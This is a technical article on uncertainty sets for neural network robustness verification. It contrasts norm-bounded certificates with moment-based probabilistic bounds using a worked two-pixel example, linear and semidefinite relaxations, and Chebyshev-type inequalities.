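# Norm-bounded and moment-based uncertainty sets in neural network robustness analysis

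## Two ways to describe what may happen to an input

Robustness analysis of neural networks studies whether a network's output stays acceptable when something disturbs its input. To prove this for cases that haven't been tested, an analyst must first specify which disturbances count. This specification is the uncertainty set. A norm-bounded set contains every input within a stated distance of a nominal one. A moment-based set, or moment set for short, treats the disturbance as random and contains every probability distribution of the input with a given mean and covariance (the "first two moments").

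If the camera supplying an image classifier photographs the same still scene twice, the two images differ slightly in nearly every pixel. *An extensible software platform for automated operational and characterization testing* (2026) reports that the typical pixel scattered by about 3.7 steps of the brightness scale in 100 frames that one scientific camera took in darkness. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (Wei, Fu and colleagues, 2020) traces such noise to four main sources. Photons arrive at random, so their count varies even in a perfect sensor. The electronics add read noise, which has more extreme values than a bell curve. Row noise shifts all the pixels in a row by the same amount, and rounding to whole steps adds an error of at most half a step.

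Proving anything about the classifier requires an assumption about this camera's noise. One could set a hard limit on how far any pixel can deviate, but of the four noise sources only rounding has an obvious limit. One could specify the full distribution of the noise, but Wei and colleagues found that the shape of the read noise differs from camera to camera. The mean and variance are easier to obtain, and the European Machine Vision Association's *Standard for Characterization of Image Sensors and Cameras* (2021) describes how to compute them from measured gray values.

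### The terms, on a network with two pixels

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer except the last multiplies its input xᵏ by a weight matrix Wᵏ, adds a bias vector bᵏ and applies an activation function φ to each entry, so its output is xᵏ⁺¹ = φ(Wᵏxᵏ + bᵏ). The activation function is often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer omits φ, and its output is the network's output f(x). A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

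This example network, small enough to check by hand, classifies two neighbouring pixels in the same row, x₁ and x₂, as a flat patch or an edge. Its hidden layer computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The "edge" score is their sum, |x₁ − x₂|, and the "flat" score is always 6. The true scene is flat, with both pixels at brightness 50.

The **safe set** S contains the acceptable outputs, here those in which "flat" scores higher than "edge". The **margin** is the score of the right class minus the score of a rival, here 6 − |x₁ − x₂|. At (50, 50) it is 6. Noise that changes the input to (52, 49) reduces the margin to 3, while noise that changes it to (54, 47) reduces the margin to −1 and produces a wrong answer. With more classes, there is one margin per rival, and *DualApp* (2022) states robustness as the condition that every margin is positive at every allowed input.

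A **norm** measures the size of a disturbance. The l∞ norm is the largest change in any pixel, and the l2 norm is the straight-line length, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The **norm ball** of radius ε around a nominal input x₀ is the set of all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. The disturbance (3, −3) has size 3 in the l∞ norm and √18 ≈ 4.24 in the l2 norm. The gap grows with the number of pixels. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 image is off by 3, the l∞ size is still 3 but the l2 size is 84, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

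A **certificate** is a mathematical proof, produced by computation, that a guarantee holds under stated assumptions. The two-pixel network has a one-line certificate: if neither pixel moves by more than ε, the difference between them is at most 2ε, so the margin stays positive for every ε below 3. In the l2 norm, the same argument works for every ε below 4.24. A method's certified radius is the largest distance for which it can prove the guarantee.

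A method is **sound** if it never certifies anything false. A program that reported an l∞ radius of 2 for this network would be sound but conservative, because its claim is true but weaker than it could be. A program that reported 4 would be unsound, because the network misclassifies (53.5, 46.5), which lies inside that ball. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the ideal radius from the one an implementation computes, which may not be sound even if the method is sound on paper.

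Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, that even a sound certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network is confidently wrong at x₀, it stays wrong throughout the ball. The two-pixel example avoids this problem only because it assumes the right answer is known.

The remaining terms concern random inputs. The **mean** μ is the average input, here (50, 50). The **covariance** Σ is a matrix with the variance of each pixel on the diagonal and, off the diagonal, the average product of two pixels' deviations from their means. Suppose that row noise has variance 2 and that each pixel adds independent noise of its own, also with variance 2. Each pixel then has variance 4, or a standard deviation of 2. The covariance between the pixels is 2, because they share the row noise:

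Σ = [4 2; 2 4]

**Mahalanobis distance**, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), is the distance from the mean measured in standard deviations, taking covariance into account. The disturbances (3, 3) and (3, −3) are equally large in both the l2 and the l∞ norm, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.73 and 3, because row noise often moves the two pixels together and never apart. This difference matters here because the network is fooled only when the pixels move apart.

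A **semidefinite program** (SDP) is a convex optimisation problem whose unknown is a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. A small example is to find the largest c for which the matrix [4 c; c 4] meets this requirement. Its eigenvalues are 4 + c and 4 − c, so the answer is 4, which is also the largest possible covariance between two pixels that each have variance 4. Convexity is useful because a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

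### Two guarantees

With a norm-bounded set the guarantee reads "every input in the set is safe":

f(x) ∈ S for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

With a moment set it reads "for every distribution with this mean and covariance, the output is safe with probability at least p":

Pr(f(X) ∈ S) ≥ p for every distribution of X with mean μ and covariance Σ.

For the two-pixel network, the norm-bounded guarantee holds in the l∞ norm with, say, ε = 2.9, and the moment guarantee holds with p = 8/9. The difference x₁ − x₂ has mean 0 and variance 4 + 4 − 2·2 = 4, so its standard deviation is 2, and a mistake requires a difference of at least three standard deviations. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of that is at most 1/9 for any distribution with these moments. If the two pixels' noise were uncorrelated, the variance of the difference would be 8 and the bound would be 2/9, so accounting for the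 row noise the pixels share halves the bound.

The two statements differ in scope as well as in the number p. The norm-bounded guarantee holds for every input inside the ball and does not cover inputs outside it. The moment guarantee allows failures, up to one image in nine here, but sets no limit on how far a single image may deviate.

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) drew this contrast for neural networks in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*. They noted that most earlier work assumed a bounded set of inputs and so gave a yes-or-no answer, which does not show what proportion of the inputs is unsafe. They instead treated the input as random and possibly unbounded, with only its mean and covariance known, and used a semidefinite program to bound the network's output.

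### Both sets as families of distributions

A norm-bounded set is a set of points, so the image (52, 49) is either in it or not. A moment set is a set of distributions, so a single image cannot be a member of it. Any image is compatible with the mean and covariance above if it occurs rarely enough.

Distributionally robust optimisation provides a common language for comparing the two descriptions. It looks for decisions that hold up under the worst distribution in a family, which it calls an ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the families in use, including the two sets discussed here. The moment set appears there as the "Chebyshev ambiguity set". A norm ball corresponds to the family of all distributions supported on the ball, meaning those that never produce a point outside it.

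Replacing the points of the ball with the family of all distributions supported on it preserves the norm-bounded guarantee. If every point of the ball is safe, the output is safe with probability 1 under every distribution in the family. If any point is unsafe, the family includes the distribution that puts all its probability on that point, and under it the output is safe with probability 0. The lowest probability of safety over the family is therefore 1 when the norm-bounded guarantee holds and 0 otherwise. For a moment set, the lowest probability can fall between 0 and 1. Each distribution in the set must have the prescribed mean and scatter, so none can put all its probability on one unsafe point.

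In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) use a single formulation of this kind for neural networks. They fix a set of input distributions and require the output distribution to satisfy a condition for every input distribution in the set. They represent the norm ball as the set of point masses at its points, which gives the same guarantee as the ball itself. If the condition is that the probability of an unsafe output is at most δ, the norm-bounded guarantee uses the ball with δ = 0, and the moment guarantee uses the moment set with δ = 1 − p.

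In these terms, neither family contains the other. An example is the l∞ ball of radius 2.9 around (50, 50) and the moment set with the mean and covariance above.

- A miscalibrated camera that always reads (52, 48) is in the ball's family. It is not in the moment set, since its mean is wrong and it has no scatter.
- Now take a camera with rare glitches. The row offset and each pixel's own error are independent, and each is zero in 98% of images and otherwise +10 or −10 with equal chance. Each has variance 100 × 0.02 = 2, so this camera has exactly the required mean and covariance and belongs to the moment set. But about 6% of its images fall outside the ball.

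The families can overlap. For example, both include noise that moves each pixel by exactly 2, up or down with equal chance, and moves both pixels in the same direction three times out of four. If the ball's radius is below 2, the families have no member in common, because a pixel that always stays less than 2 away from its mean cannot have a variance of 4.

Distributions in the same moment set can affect a real classifier differently. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) tests this on a classifier that reads 8-by-8 images of handwritten digits through one hidden layer of 32 neurons. Kishida fed it random inputs from six families of distributions, all with the mean and covariance of the images of the digit 6. The classifier labelled every sample a 6 under the uniform and normal distributions, but only 94.3% of them under Student's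 t-distribution, which produces more extreme values. These sample counts don't establish how the classifier behaves under other distributions in the moment set, which a guarantee for the set must also cover.

### Three positions

An analyst certifying the camera's classifier can therefore start from a norm bound or from two moments. The analyst can also use more information about the distribution, either its full form or samples from it. For example, in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume Gaussian noise and compute an interval guaranteed to contain the probability of a safe output.

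These positions differ in how conservative the guarantee is and whether its assumptions hold for the system in use. Stronger assumptions can give a less conservative guarantee, but they are less likely to hold. If the noise in the two-pixel example is Gaussian, the network is right 99.7% of the time, and the guarantee of 8/9 from the moments alone seems needlessly weak. The glitchy camera's noise has the same mean and covariance, but it makes the network fail on 3.9% of images, more than ten times as often as the Gaussian calculation predicts. The 8/9 guarantee still holds for that camera. The norm-bounded certificate is also true, but it does not apply to the images in which the glitches occur.

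## The case for checking every input within a norm bound

Brau and colleagues trace the study of worst-case disturbances to computer security, which still gives the clearest argument for the norm-bounded guarantee. An attacker searches for a disturbance that works rather than drawing one at random. A network that fails on one noisy image in a million can therefore fail every time against an attacker who has found that image. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) assume an attacker who knows the whole network and may pick any input in an l∞ ball. They describe an arms race in which attackers keep breaking published defences, including seven from a single conference in 2018. A certificate covers every attack inside the stated ball, including those that nobody has invented yet.

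The argument doesn't require an attacker. Brau and colleagues use the word "attack" for convenience but note that their mathematics doesn't require intent. They object that testing shows how a network handles the disturbances in the test but gives no guarantee about any others.

Some errors also have a hard limit. Rounding to 8 bits changes each pixel value by at most half a step, so an l∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the unrounded image contains every possible result. On the two-pixel network, rounding a flat scene leaves a margin of at least 5. The proof doesn't depend on how often each rounding error occurs, so the bound still holds if those frequencies change.

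The task is to show that the smallest margin over the ball is positive. For ReLU networks an exact check is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Practical methods use a **relaxation**, a simpler description of the network that includes all its real behaviour and perhaps more. The smallest margin under the relaxation can't exceed the true one, so if it is positive, the network is safe. If it is negative, the network may be unsafe or the relaxation may be too loose.

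### Carrying lines back to the input

Linear bound propagation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. The best-known tools that do this belong to the CROWN family, and *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-step procedure in detail.

1. For each neuron, find an interval [l, u] that contains the ReLU's input z for every x in the ball.
2. Replace the ReLU with lines. If l ≥ 0 it always returns z, and if u ≤ 0 it always returns zero, so one line is exact. Otherwise its output lies below the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), and above the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1.
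3. Start from the margin and work backwards. Wherever a ReLU output has a positive coefficient, substitute its lower line, and wherever it has a negative one, substitute its upper line. Each substitution can only lower the result. At the input this leaves a linear bound: margin ≥ gᵀx + h.
4. Minimise that bound over the ball. The minimum is gᵀx₀ + h − ε‖g‖\*, where ‖g‖\* is the **dual norm** of g, the most that gᵀx can change per unit of radius. For an l∞ ball it is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, since the worst disturbance moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction. For an l2 ball it is the l2 norm of g.

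Suppose the two-pixel camera reads (52, 50) and the analyst wants to certify an l∞ radius of 1.5. The first ReLU's input, z₁ = x₁ − x₂, ranges from −1 to 5, and the second's, z₂ = x₂ − x₁, ranges from −5 to 1. Both outputs enter the margin with a minus sign, so both need their upper lines:

max(0, z₁) ≤ 5(z₁ + 1)/6 and max(0, z₂) ≤ (z₂ + 5)/6.

Substituting them into the margin, 6 − max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂), gives

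margin ≥ 13/3 − (2/3)(x₁ − x₂).

At (52, 50) the right-hand side is 3. Its coefficients are −2/3 and 2/3, so the dual norm is 4/3 and the minimum over the ball is 3 − 1.5 × 4/3 = 1. Because this minimum is positive, the prediction holds throughout the ball. The bound is also exact, since at (53.5, 48.5) the pixels differ by 5 and the real margin is 1. The lines underestimate the real margin by 1 at the centre of the ball, where it is 4, but match it at the worst input.

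The lines that bound each neuron's output from above are often loose at the worst input. Raghunathan and colleagues give an example with two neurons, max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum of the two outputs never exceeds 2. The upper lines are (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which add up to x₁ + 2, so the method gives an upper bound of 3. At x = (1, 0), the lines allow each neuron to reach 1.5, though each actually outputs 1. The bound is loose because each line is drawn for one neuron separately, without accounting for how the two neurons constrain each other.

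Some tools recover part of this loss. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to get the best bound. β-CROWN also splits the problem into two cases, one where a given ReLU is on and one where it is off, and the ReLU is exactly linear in each. Each split can double the number of cases.

### Adding up quadratic relations

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, replace the lines with relations between each neuron's input and output. A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies

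y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y² = zy.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities pick the larger, so together the three relations describe the ReLU exactly. For any two neurons i and j, in the same layer or in different ones, a further relation holds:

(yⱼ − yᵢ)² ≤ (yⱼ − yᵢ)(zⱼ − zᵢ).

It is true because both neurons apply the same function, and the slope between any two points on that function is between 0 and 1. Separate lines leave out this coupling between neurons.

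A certificate is a weighted sum of such relations. On the two-pixel network, write d for x₁ − x₂, r for the largest size d can have in the ball, and s for the edge score y₁ + y₂. The ReLU equations are y₁² = dy₁ and y₂² = −dy₂. With their help, one can check by expanding the right-hand side that

2r(r − s) = (r² − d²) + (s − r)² + (y₁ − y₂ − d)².

The first term on the right is never negative because |d| ≤ r in the ball, and the other two are squares. So s can't exceed r, and the margin is at least 6 − r. Around (50, 50), this gives the same limits as the one-line certificate, 3 for the l∞ radius and 4.24 for the l2 radius.

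For a larger network a computer has to find the weights. Collect the inputs, the neuron outputs and the number 1 in a vector v. Every relation then takes the form vᵀQv ≥ 0 for some matrix Q. A box, for example, gives (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0 for each pixel. The analyst attaches an unknown multiplier to each relation, which must be nonnegative for an inequality and can have either sign for an equation. Adding up the input relations gives a matrix M_in, and adding up the ReLU relations gives M_mid. The safety condition becomes vᵀM_out v ≤ 0. The solver then looks for multipliers that satisfy

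M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. If they exist, vᵀ(M_in + M_mid + M_out)v ≤ 0 for every v. For any v that comes from an input in the set, the first two terms are nonnegative, so the third can't be positive and the output is safe. Control engineers call this argument the S-procedure. The matrices depend linearly on the multipliers, which makes the search a semidefinite program.

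The relaxation comes from requiring the matrix inequality to hold for every v, even vectors that no input to the network could produce. For Raghunathan and colleagues' pair of neurons, a semidefinite program built from the three ReLU relations bounds the sum at 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which is tighter than the 3 obtained with lines but still above the true maximum of 2. They prove that the advantage over lines grows with the square root of the dimension for networks with random weights, but they find that lines are tighter for a single neuron in isolation.

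The method also covers activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, whose slopes lie between 0 and 1. Its drawback is the time and memory it needs. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, and Fazlyab and colleagues let the analyst drop some relations to save time, which loosens the bound. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) reports that the running time of standard solvers grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons and the memory with the fourth, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16.

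Dathathri and colleagues wrote a solver whose memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Any admissible multipliers give a valid bound, so the solver can stop before it finds the best ones. They measured **verified accuracy**, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a method certifies. The networks had been trained against attacks but not to be easy to verify. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, verified accuracy rose from 1% with linear relaxations to 88% with the solver, at an l∞ radius of a tenth of the brightness range. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it rose from 6% to 40% at a radius of two brightness steps out of 255.

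### Two sources of conservatism

If a method fails to certify an input that causes no trouble in practice, its relaxation may be too loose. Attacking the network can test this, because the true share of robust images lies between the share a verifier proves robust and the share an attack fails to break. Chiu and colleagues attacked a 994-neuron network on MNIST at an l2 radius of 1 and failed to break 54% of the images. A full semidefinite program proved 53% robust and α-CROWN proved 1.5%, so nearly all of α-CROWN's shortfall came from its relaxation. More computation can reduce this kind of conservatism.

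More computation does not help if the set itself is the problem. For the two-pixel network at (50, 50) with an l∞ radius of 4, the guarantee fails because (54, 46) is in the ball and produces a wrong answer. The unsafe inputs fill only two corners of the square, one sixteenth of its area, and row noise makes them even less likely because it moves both pixels together. An exact verifier would still report a failure, even if the corners were a millionth of the area. That is the right result against an attacker, who needs only one unsafe input, but for random noise it discards most of what an engineer would want to know.

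### Scale and tightness in 2025 and 2026

Chiu and colleagues note that many of the highly ranked tools in VNN-COMP, the international competition for neural network verifiers, rely on bound propagation. These tools do best with l∞ balls, in which each pixel can change independently. Given an l2 ball, they compute linear bounds over the box that encloses it. The corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, where n is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, this factor is about 55.

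*SDP-CROWN* keeps the slopes of the lines and recalculates their offsets for the ball itself. For −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) on the disc of radius 1, ordinary bound propagation gives the lower bound −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1, whose minimum on the disc is −1.71. *SDP-CROWN* changes the offset from −1 to −0.71, which raises the minimum to −1.41, the exact value. Chiu and colleagues find the offset by solving a small semidefinite program with a formula, which adds one parameter per layer. They prove that the resulting bound can be tighter by a factor of up to √n.

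The table gives some of their results as percentages of 200 test images. "Attack bound" is the share of images that their attack failed to break. "Case splitting" is the best result from three tools that split uncertain ReLUs into separate cases. "Layer product" is a crude bound that multiplies the maximum factors by which each layer can amplify a disturbance. Radii are l2 distances with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

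| Network | Neurons | Radius | Attack bound | SDP-CROWN | Case splitting | α-CROWN | Layer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.0 | 54 | 32.5 | 41 | 1.5 | 29 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84 | 79.5 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 9,326 | 0.094 | 55.5 | 49 | 20 | 7.5 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 65,546 | 0.031 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 47.5 |

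On the largest network, SDP-CROWN comes within nine points of the attack bound in 73 seconds per image, while the case-splitting tools take nearly five minutes and certify almost no images. On the smallest network, case splitting does better, and the full semidefinite program does better still but takes about 18 minutes per image.

These results make the state of the art look better than it is, for two reasons. First, Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to limit how strongly it amplifies disturbances, and the largest one classifies only 74% of undisturbed images correctly. Second, the radii are tiny. An l2 radius of 0.031 allows one value in the image to change by 8 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values to change by about a seventh of a step each.

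Another approach builds the guarantee into the network. A **Lipschitz constant** L limits how much the scores can change per unit of change in the input. In the l2 norm, a prediction holds within a radius of at least margin/(L√2), where the margin is the lead over the closest rival. Brau and colleagues emphasise that computing this radius takes a single pass through the network and no separate verifier. However, overestimating L shrinks the radius. On the two-pixel network at (50, 50), the true constant of √2 gives a radius of 3, against an ideal 4.24, while multiplying the constants of the two layers gives L = 2√2 and a radius of only 1.5.

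Designers therefore constrain each layer's Lipschitz constant during training, usually to 1. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard network had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 photograph but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. The survey also cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training data added about 5% to certified accuracy.

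The survey also describes limits of certification. Standard attention layers, the core of transformer models, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Software errors can also produce false certificates. In one case they describe, researchers exploited flaws in a certifier until it reported 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust to a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

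For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) quotes a certified accuracy of 35.0% at an l2 radius of 0.14, from a deterministic method published in 2023. In the paper's own tests, randomized smoothing, which takes the network's most common answer over many noisy copies of each image, reached 56.08%. It needed 2,000 passes per image, and its guarantee holds only with a stated statistical confidence. The networks also differed, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost by requiring certainty.

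### Noise that nobody chose

One objection to norm bounds is that sensor noise isn't aimed at a network's weak spot. Brau and colleagues concede that worst-case disturbances, though easy to compute, rarely occur by chance unless they are large. Zargarbashi and colleagues add that most inputs to a deployed system are clean, so a computationally heavy check on each one is wasteful. Whether an adversary chooses the disturbances or they arise at random depends on the application, but a defender of norm bounds can answer the objection even for pure noise.

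One reply is to choose a radius large enough to cover the noise. A small radius is enough for rounding errors, because they are at most half a brightness step, which is a quarter of the l∞ radius that Dathathri and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

Covering sensor noise requires a much larger radius. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 steps. The typical l2 size of the disturbance is then 2 × √3072, or about 111 steps, while the largest radius that Chiu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 was 24 steps. The l∞ radius can be smaller, but if the noise is Gaussian, it must still be about 9 steps to contain the noise in 99% of images. The 9-step figure depends on the shape of the distribution. If the noise is unbounded, no ball contains all of it, so an analyst who wants to cover most of it has to know how often large deviations occur.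 The norm bound was meant to avoid that kind of assumption.

The two-pixel network also shows a problem with the shape of norm balls. Suppose the analyst wants to cover every disturbance up to a Mahalanobis distance of 2.5. Row noise can then push both pixels the same way by 4.33 each, so an l2 ball needs a radius of 6.12. A single pixel can move by as much as 5, so an l∞ ball needs a radius of 5. The largest certifiable radii are 4.24 for the l2 ball and 3 for the l∞ ball. Certification fails for both because they also contain large disturbances that push the pixel values apart, which this noise seldom produces.

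The other reply is to keep the worst-case guarantee and change the norm. A **weighted norm** that uses the inverse of the noise covariance Σ measures a disturbance by its Mahalanobis distance, so a ball of radius r is an ellipsoid, long in the directions where the noise is large and short where it is small. Within it, a linear function aᵀx changes by at most r√(aᵀΣa), which is r times its standard deviation. The difference between the two pixels has a standard deviation of 2, so it changes by at most 2r, and the network is safe for every r below 3. At r = 2.5 the margin never drops below 1, so the network passes the check for the same disturbances that made it fail with both earlier balls.

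Existing tools need little adjustment to handle an ellipsoid. Writing x = x₀ + Σ^(1/2)u turns the ellipsoid into an l2 ball for u and adds one linear layer to the front of the network. Bound propagation then has the same limitations as with any other l2 ball. The quadratic-constraint method of Fazlyab and colleagues describes the ellipsoid with a single constraint, whereas a box requires one per pixel. The same method works for a confidence ellipsoid, which contains the random input with a stated probability, although finding its size takes a separate argument.

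The weighted norm has its own drawbacks. Someone must estimate the covariance, which for a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million distinct entries, and an error in it gives the ellipsoid the wrong shape. Someone must also still choose the radius. The guarantee is weaker against an attacker, whose disturbances needn't follow the sensor's covariance. In the two-pixel example, an l2 ball of radius 4.2 is certifiable and contains the disturbance (2.9, −2.9). The ellipsoid with r = 2.5 excludes this disturbance because noise rarely pushes the pixels that far apart, but an attacker would do so deliberately.

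## The case for assuming only a mean and a covariance

An analyst who shapes a norm ball to fit the noise already needs the noise's covariance and still has to choose a radius. Supporters of the moment set use the mean and covariance but no radius. They instead choose an acceptable failure probability, α, and ask whether the failure probability could exceed α under any distribution with that mean and covariance.

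Their case starts from what an engineer can find out. *Distributionally robust chance constraints*, a paper on optimisation with partly known randomness, notes that a finite sample is enough to estimate a mean and a covariance. If the noise is roughly Gaussian, a hundred frames from the two-pixel camera give each pixel's standard deviation to within about 7%. The same frames would probably contain no trace of a glitch that occurs once in ten thousand frames, so a model of the full distribution has to guess how often such glitches happen. (The estimated variance would miss the glitch too, so the argument needs a variance that can be trusted.)

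The moment set also includes unbounded noise, which no norm ball can contain. Deviations from the mean can be arbitrarily large, as long as large ones are rare enough to keep the variance at its stated value.

Another reason to assume only a mean and a covariance is the risk of guessing the distribution's shape wrongly. Kuhn and colleagues describe two older approaches to decisions under uncertainty. An optimiser that assumes one exact distribution can be sensitive to errors in it, while one that treats every point of a set alike can be too cautious. The moment set lies between the two. It uses the scatter of the noise, and its guarantee holds even if we guess the shape wrongly, as in the glitchy camera example.

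The usual central limit theorem does not justify treating the margin on a real image as Gaussian when only the mean and covariance of the pixel errors are known. The margin is a sum of errors from thousands of pixels, but the theorem requires those errors to be independent, and a covariance matrix can establish only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, prove that for uncorrelated errors the worst case does not improve as the number of terms grows.

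Even simple noise can cause this failure. Suppose that nine frames in ten are free of noise, and that in each remaining frame every pixel has an independent, zero-mean Gaussian error with variance 10. Across all frames, each pixel's error has variance 1, and the errors of different pixels are uncorrelated. The sum of the errors exceeds three of its standard deviations in 1.7% of frames, however many pixels there are, compared with 0.13% for Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance.

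### A bound for one linear margin

The simplest case is a **linear margin**, Y = aᵀx + b, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The input mean μ and covariance Σ determine the margin's mean, m = aᵀμ + b, and its variance, v = aᵀΣa. Suppose m is positive, so the classifier is right on the average input. The classifier fails when Y is zero or less.

To bound the probability of failure, take any number c above 0 and look at the function (c − y)²/c². It is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever y ≤ 0. So it is never below the function that equals 1 on failures and 0 otherwise, whose average is the failure probability. Therefore

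Pr(Y ≤ 0) ≤ E[(c − Y)²]/c² = (v + (c − m)²)/c².

The right-hand side depends only on the mean and the variance. It is smallest at c = m + v/m, and substituting that value gives

Pr(Y ≤ 0) ≤ v/(v + m²).

This is the one-sided Chebyshev bound, or Cantelli's inequality. If the mean lies k standard deviations above zero, the bound is 1/(1 + k²). This is always a little tighter than the ordinary Chebyshev bound of 1/k², which also counts deviations in the harmless direction. Bertsimas and Popescu trace the one-sided bound back at least to an exercise in Uspensky's 1937 textbook and complain that later textbooks mostly ignored it.

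Given only the margin's mean m and variance v, the bound v/(v + m²) on the probability of failure is the best possible, because one distribution attains it. In that distribution, the margin is 0 with probability v/(v + m²) and m + v/m otherwise. Its mean is m and its variance is v, and a margin of 0 counts as a failure.

We can replace the two-pixel network with a linear detector that looks for edges in one direction only. It reports an edge when x₁ exceeds x₂ by 6 or more, so its margin on a flat scene is 6 − (x₁ − x₂). With the camera's covariance, the margin has mean 6 and variance 4, and the bound on the failure rate is 4/40, or 10%. In the worst case, the first pixel is 6 steps brighter than the second in one image out of ten and two thirds of a step darker in the other nine. With Gaussian noise, the detector would fail in 0.13% of images.

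### Regions with many pixels

With more inputs, failures fill a region of the input space, and the question is how much probability a distribution from the moment set can place there. For a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, only the Mahalanobis distance d from the mean to the region matters:

worst-case probability = 1/(1 + d²).

Marshall and Olkin proved an equivalent result around 1960, and Bertsimas and Popescu give this form of it with a new proof. The upper bound follows from Cantelli's inequality. A hyperplane through x\*, the point of the region nearest to the mean, separates the region from the ellipsoid of radius d. The hyperplane is d standard deviations from the mean along its normal, so the probability of falling beyond it, where the whole region lies, is at most 1/(1 + d²).

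A distribution that attains the bound puts probability 1/(1 + d²) on x\* and the rest on other points, chosen so that the overall mean and covariance match their prescribed values. Bertsimas and Popescu show that n other points are enough for n inputs. For the edge detector, the nearest failure is (53, 47), at a Mahalanobis distance of 3. The worst camera reads (53, 47) in 10% of images, and (51.5, 52.2) and (47.8, 48.5) in 45% each. Up to rounding, this distribution has the same mean and covariance as the original noise.

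A weakness of the formula is that it depends on the distance to the unsafe region but not on the region's size. If the detector failed only at the single point (53, 47), the worst-case probability would still be 10%, because the worst camera produces exactly that reading, even though the probability would be zero under any smooth noise distribution.

Vandenberghe, Boyd and Comanor (2007), in *Generalized Chebyshev Bounds via Semidefinite Programming*, concede that the worst-case distribution will often be unrealistic and the bound too conservative. A supporter can answer that ruling out the three-reading camera requires someone to vouch for a further fact about the noise, such as that its distribution has a single peak. This is a good answer when nobody can vouch for such a fact. But Kuhn and colleagues point out that with ample data an analyst can safely exclude many of the distributions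 in a moment set.

The region outside an ellipsoid behaves differently. Suppose that every input at a Mahalanobis distance of r or more is unsafe. This region surrounds the mean, so it isn't convex, and the worst-case probability for n inputs is

min(1, n/r²).

At most n/r² of the probability can lie at a Mahalanobis distance of r or more from the mean. The squared distance averages exactly n under every distribution in the moment set, because each of n independent directions contributes 1. If more than n/r² of the probability lay that far out, the average would exceed n. When r² is at least n, a distribution reaches the bound by putting probability 1/(2r²) on each of the 2n points where the axes of the ellipsoid of radius r meet its surface, and the rest on the mean. When r² is smaller than n, the bound is 1, because all the probability can lie on the ellipsoid of radius √n.

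For two pixels and r = 3, this gives 2/9, or 22%, compared with 10% for a convex region at the same distance. A convex region lies on one side of the mean, so only scatter in one direction can put probability in it. The outside of an ellipsoid surrounds the mean, so scatter in every direction contributes. The difference is much larger for an image with thousands of inputs.

### One search for a quadratic

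The proofs of these bounds follow one pattern. Each starts from a quadratic function of the input that is nonnegative everywhere and at least 1 on the unsafe region. The average of such a function is an upper bound on the probability of failure, and because the function is quadratic, the mean and the covariance determine its average. Writing the function as

h(x) = xᵀPx + 2qᵀx + s,

with a symmetric matrix P, a vector q and a number s, its average over any distribution in the moment set is

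E[h(X)] = tr(PΣ) + μᵀPμ + 2qᵀμ + s,

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The best bound comes from the quadratic with the smallest average. For the two-pixel camera photographing a flat scene, the best quadratics are as follows.

| Unsafe region | Best quadratic | Its average |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ exceeds x₂ by 6 or more | (x₁ − x₂ + 2/3)² / (20/3)² | 1/10 |
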